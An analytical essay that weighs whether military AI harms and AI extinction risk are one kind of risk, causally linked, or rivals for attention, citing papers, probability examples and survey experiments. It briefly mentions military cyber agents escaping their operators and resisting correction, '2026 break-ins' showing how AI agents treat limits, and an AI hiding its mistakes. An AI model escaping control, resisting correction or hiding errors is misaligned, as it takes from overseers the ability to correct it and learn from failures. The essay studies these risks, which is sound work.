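Some weapons could also resist correction. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that both AI safety researchers and military ethicists have underestimated the catastrophic risk from AI agents that armed forces use for cyberattacks. If such an agent spread beyond its operators' reach, that would be both a military accident and a loss of control.

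### One category

The opposite argument starts from the way software fails:

1. Many military accidents happen because software does what its designers specified instead of what they wanted.
2. A misaligned advanced AI would fail in the same way.
3. AI systems become more capable and independent by degrees, with no clear point at which a new kind of failure begins.

Conclusion: the two are a single kind of risk that differs in degree, and work on one should help with the other.

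Few writers defend the whole argument, but several support parts of it. Scharre's broad definition of "loss of control" puts small and large failures in the same class. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) supports the third premise by arguing that AI could become a source of existential risk without reaching human-level intelligence. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) describes how researchers connect small failures to large ones. They note that existing systems often reach their stated goals in unintended and sometimes dangerous ways, which suggests that aligning more capable systems will be hard too.

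Stuart Russell compares the problem to that of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. The loss of the Tornado in 2003 fits this comparison well, because the Patriot system's software did what its designers had specified.

Other cases fit the argument for one category badly. The software that recommended the Minab school as a target apparently worked as intended but used an outdated record. According to the officers who used Lavender, the army knew the system's error rate and accepted it. The drone that hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia would have done more of what its operators wanted if it had worked better.

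A defender could stretch the category to include bad records, hurried reviewers and reckless commanders, since these also lead to unintended results. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider the claim that AI threatens humanity only through human weaknesses such as carelessness and malice, so that dealing with those weaknesses would be enough. They reply that if every harm from technology counts as human weakness, the claim is trivially true and gives no guidance. A single category for all unintended results has the same defect, because it would not help anyone decide whether to correct code, update a database or study how AI systems deceive people.

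A narrower claim is more useful. A missile defence engineer and a researcher training a language model face a similar problem when a specification leaves out something people care about.

### A causal link

A third group of writers is less interested in whether the risks resemble each other. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrow a term from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk factor does not itself end humanity, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. Applied to military AI, the argument is:

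1. Military AI makes great-power war, arms races and the weakening of institutions more likely.
2. Each of these makes an existential catastrophe more likely.

Conclusion: military AI raises existential risk, even if no weapon ever escapes its operators' control.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several routes from current AI to existential risk. Rivalry over AI could raise tensions between nuclear states until one strikes first, or encourage states to develop biological weapons. A race could also lead governments and companies to cut corners on safety, which would be most dangerous if they were still doing it when someone built a human-level AI. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power permanently. Social media algorithms can spread political polarisation and false information, which could leave governments less able to deal with any of these dangers. The last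 two routes depend as much on police and advertising technology as on weapons.

Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, concentrates on the military routes in its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*. It calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" because they could speed up decisions, encourage automation bias and make accidents and escalation more likely. It recommends that donors support research and confidence-building measures between the leading military powers instead of a treaty banning the weapons. One such measure would be an agreement to warn each other before large drone exercises. The weak result in Geneva in November 2026 supports Founders Pledge's doubts about a treaty.

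Maas and colleagues asked whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths within a few years, across several regions. This threshold is far below Grey and Segerie's, which is a tenth of humanity. Maas and colleagues thought autonomous weapons alone were unlikely to cause such a catastrophe soon, partly because of production limits. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy only 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

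That reason is now out of date. If drones get through at the rate assumed earlier, killing a million people would take five million drones, and Ukraine alone makes millions a year. The other reasons still apply. The attackers would have to get the drones to their targets, and a state that wanted to kill on this scale might already have more destructive weapons.

Maas and colleagues consider AI much more dangerous in combination with nuclear weapons. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, names the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications as the most serious long-term risk of military AI. Using AI in these systems could also remove a protection against a rogue AI. Richards and colleagues argue that an AI could not kill huge numbers of people without control of suitable weapons, and that governments can refuse to give it that control. An arms race would make it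 harder for governments to refuse.

None of this depends on the two risks being alike. An icy pavement makes broken legs more likely, although ice is not a kind of injury. For the route through war, the calculation is:

P(catastrophe) = P(war) × P(catastrophe | war) + P(no war) × P(catastrophe | no war)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a great-power war in the next 50 years is 10 percent without military AI and 12 percent with it. Suppose also that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 5 percent if there is a war and 1 percent if there isn't. The total risk is then

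without military AI: 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.40%

with military AI: 0.12 × 5% + 0.88 × 1% = 1.48%

The increase in the risk of catastrophe is 0.08 percentage points, which is the rise in the chance of war (2 points) multiplied by the extra risk that a war brings (4 points). This figure is the same whether the catastrophe comes from a nuclear winter, an engineered disease or a misaligned AI built in a hurry. So a person can consistently believe that the two categories are distinct and that one risk increases the other.

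In the example, both the rise in the chance of war and the extra risk from war are guesses, and the argument's conclusion fails if either is zero. The evidence for an effect on AI safety is also indirect. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop limits on how the military used a model, but their dispute is not evidence of pressure to skip safety tests.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most stories about AI and extinction end in one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing power. Kasirzadeh calls this decisive existential risk and distinguishes it from accumulative existential risk, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a trigger, which may be modest, causes an irreversible collapse.

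Kasirzadeh borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other. A disturbance in one part spreads to others and may grow as it spreads. Past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. In an illustrative scenario set in 2040, AI propaganda, cyberattacks on power grids, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 each make the other problems harder to solve.

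Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mostly describe AI as a risk factor that increases the danger from a separate catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. In Kasirzadeh's account, the accumulated damage is itself a large part of the catastrophe. For example, years of false intelligence reports and mistaken strikes might leave rival governments unwilling to believe each other's explanations. A false alarm that officials could once have settled with a phone call might then start a war.

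Small harms accumulate only if people fail to repair them fast enough. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience and loses 5 a year to disruptions. If it restores 4 a year, it has 40 points left after 60 years, and a 45-point shock that it could have survived at the start would destroy it. If it restores all 5, it stays at 100 points and survives the same shock.

Militaries have corrected some problems and not others. The Air Force stopped the Patriot shootings within two weeks, but the Army did not greatly lengthen its crews' training afterwards. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and does not specify the threshold for collapse, so the accumulative hypothesis does not yet provide a way to judge how close the world is to one. It does explain how someone who works only on near-term harm might also be reducing existential risk.

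### The charge of distraction

The choice between categories has practical consequences if existential risk and present harm compete for attention. In September 2026, during a wave of public alarm about AI, Jacobin complained in *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* that debates about future extinction overlook the fact that "AI weapons are already being used to kill people right now". The complaint introduced an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons. Sparrow doubted that the Zaporizhzhia drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen both the petrol station and the type of target. But the complaint does not depend on how autonomous the drone was, because the drone did kill three people.

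*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that policymakers have concentrated on whether commercial AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and have therefore neglected the surveillance and targeting that armies already do with AI. Its main example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Almost no model had been trained with that much computation at the time, so the order had little effect on current military uses.

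They also point out that commercial models learn from personal data, which could help an army or its enemies pick out people to watch or kill. They propose keeping such data out of training and perhaps separating military AI from commercial models altogether. They object to a narrow focus on hypothetical weapons, but not to all talk of catastrophe. They warn that AI errors could cause escalation between nuclear-armed states, which is close to the causal argument.

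California's SB 53 partly fits their description, because it covers expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons but not lawful federal activity. However, the limits of state power explain that gap better than distraction does.

Richards and colleagues base their version on scarcity, since governments can pass only so many laws a year, and researchers and the public can follow only so many problems. They accept some research on extinction risk but don't think it should be a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) also argues that a person misusing AI will probably be able to do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and much earlier.

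### Replies to the charge

The philosopher Huw Price replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, criticises the journal *Nature* for an editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. In simple terms, a precaution is worth taking when

probability of disaster × harm prevented > cost of the precaution.

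The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, one of Price's examples, killed seven people. Extinction would kill about eight billion, so by this rule the same precaution would be worth taking even if the probability were more than a billion times smaller.

Richards and colleagues object that an infinite loss would outweigh everything else at any probability above zero. Almost any frightening story could then justify action. Price answers that experts' estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are far from tiny. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, for instance, the median estimate was a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. These estimates are judgements, but they are too large for the objection about tiny probabilities to apply.

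Price's principle establishes that the risk of extinction caused by AI deserves attention, but it does not show that this attention takes nothing away from other problems. The principle also applies to military AI. A computer error that starts a nuclear war would be catastrophic, so someone who accepts the principle has a strong reason to care about false alarms as well.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend dividing the effort with the methods that companies use to manage risk. A company sorts its risks by likelihood and impact, then decides whether to tolerate each one, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical firm, for example, can prepare for a spill that could happen next week while also planning for the decline of its industry.

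They concede that attention may be scarce, and that some critics, who see the choice of risks as political, will refuse to discuss such a chart. But they think even bitter opponents might cooperate on a few policies, such as bans on military uses of AI. Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, similarly wants governments to deal with both kinds of risk.

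Swoboda and colleagues examine the charge as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases investment and hype, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. The second is that these effects distract from present harm. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the first premise. The release of ChatGPT, for instance, is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. They note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 while vetoing one on catastrophic risk, and that organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding.

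California has since passed SB 53, so it now has laws of both kinds. These are reasonable replies to a general charge of distraction, but none of the examples concerns weapons or targeting. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. The paper acknowledges that some trade-offs may exist.

### What the survey experiments found

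Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction in three online experiments in 2024. The experiments included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to read either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

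Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The adjusted P-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
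|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
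| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, and mostly did not reduce concern about immediate harm. The exception was in the second study, where people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower. This is weak evidence of distraction, because the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group rated immediate harm as more likely than existential harm. In a University of Zurich statement about the results, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

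The experiments are weaker evidence about military AI, because the immediate harms that worried people were ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants also read only five headlines, once, which is very different from hearing about extinction for years.

People can rate two risks as high at the same time, but a budget may force a choice between them. Suppose a foundation spends $100 million a year on AI risks, including $10 million on extinction, and raises the extinction spending to $30 million. If its total budget is fixed, spending on other work falls from $90 million to $70 million. If publicity about extinction brings in another $20 million, other work keeps its $90 million. Public concern could be the same in both cases.

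*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, interprets the experiments the same way, as evidence against the idea that individuals become distracted, but evidence that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A better test for military AI would compare the grants, staff and legislative hearings devoted to targeting before and after the 2023 extinction warnings. Even that comparison would be difficult, because the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran drew attention to the subject in the same years.

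A focus on present harms may also lead to neglect of larger risks. Founders Pledge found that the largest organisations working on autonomous weapons focused mostly on humanitarian issues, leaving few researchers and little money for the risks of escalation and nuclear war.

### The hardest objection to each position

The third premise is the weakest part of the two-category argument. If direct evidence about existential risk is scarce, researchers have more reason to use evidence from present systems. The 2026 break-ins are some of the best available evidence on how AI agents treat limits, and they involved models that can also do military work. Strictly separating the two categories could keep this evidence from the people who need it most.

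The one-category view does not easily account for what happens after a failure. Armies have learned much of what they know about safety by investigating accidents they survived, and an AI that hid its mistakes or resisted changes would take away that chance to learn. This might still be a difference of degree, but such differences can decide the outcome. In a flash war, for example, a slightly stronger reaction on each side would do so.

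The main difficulty for the causal argument is that nobody knows the net effect of military AI on existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen look for ways AI could raise that risk and deliberately leave AI's benefits aside. But AI might also expose false warnings or help inspectors verify arms agreements. If it lowered the chance of war in the earlier example from 10 to 9 percent, existential risk would fall from 1.40 to 1.36 percent.
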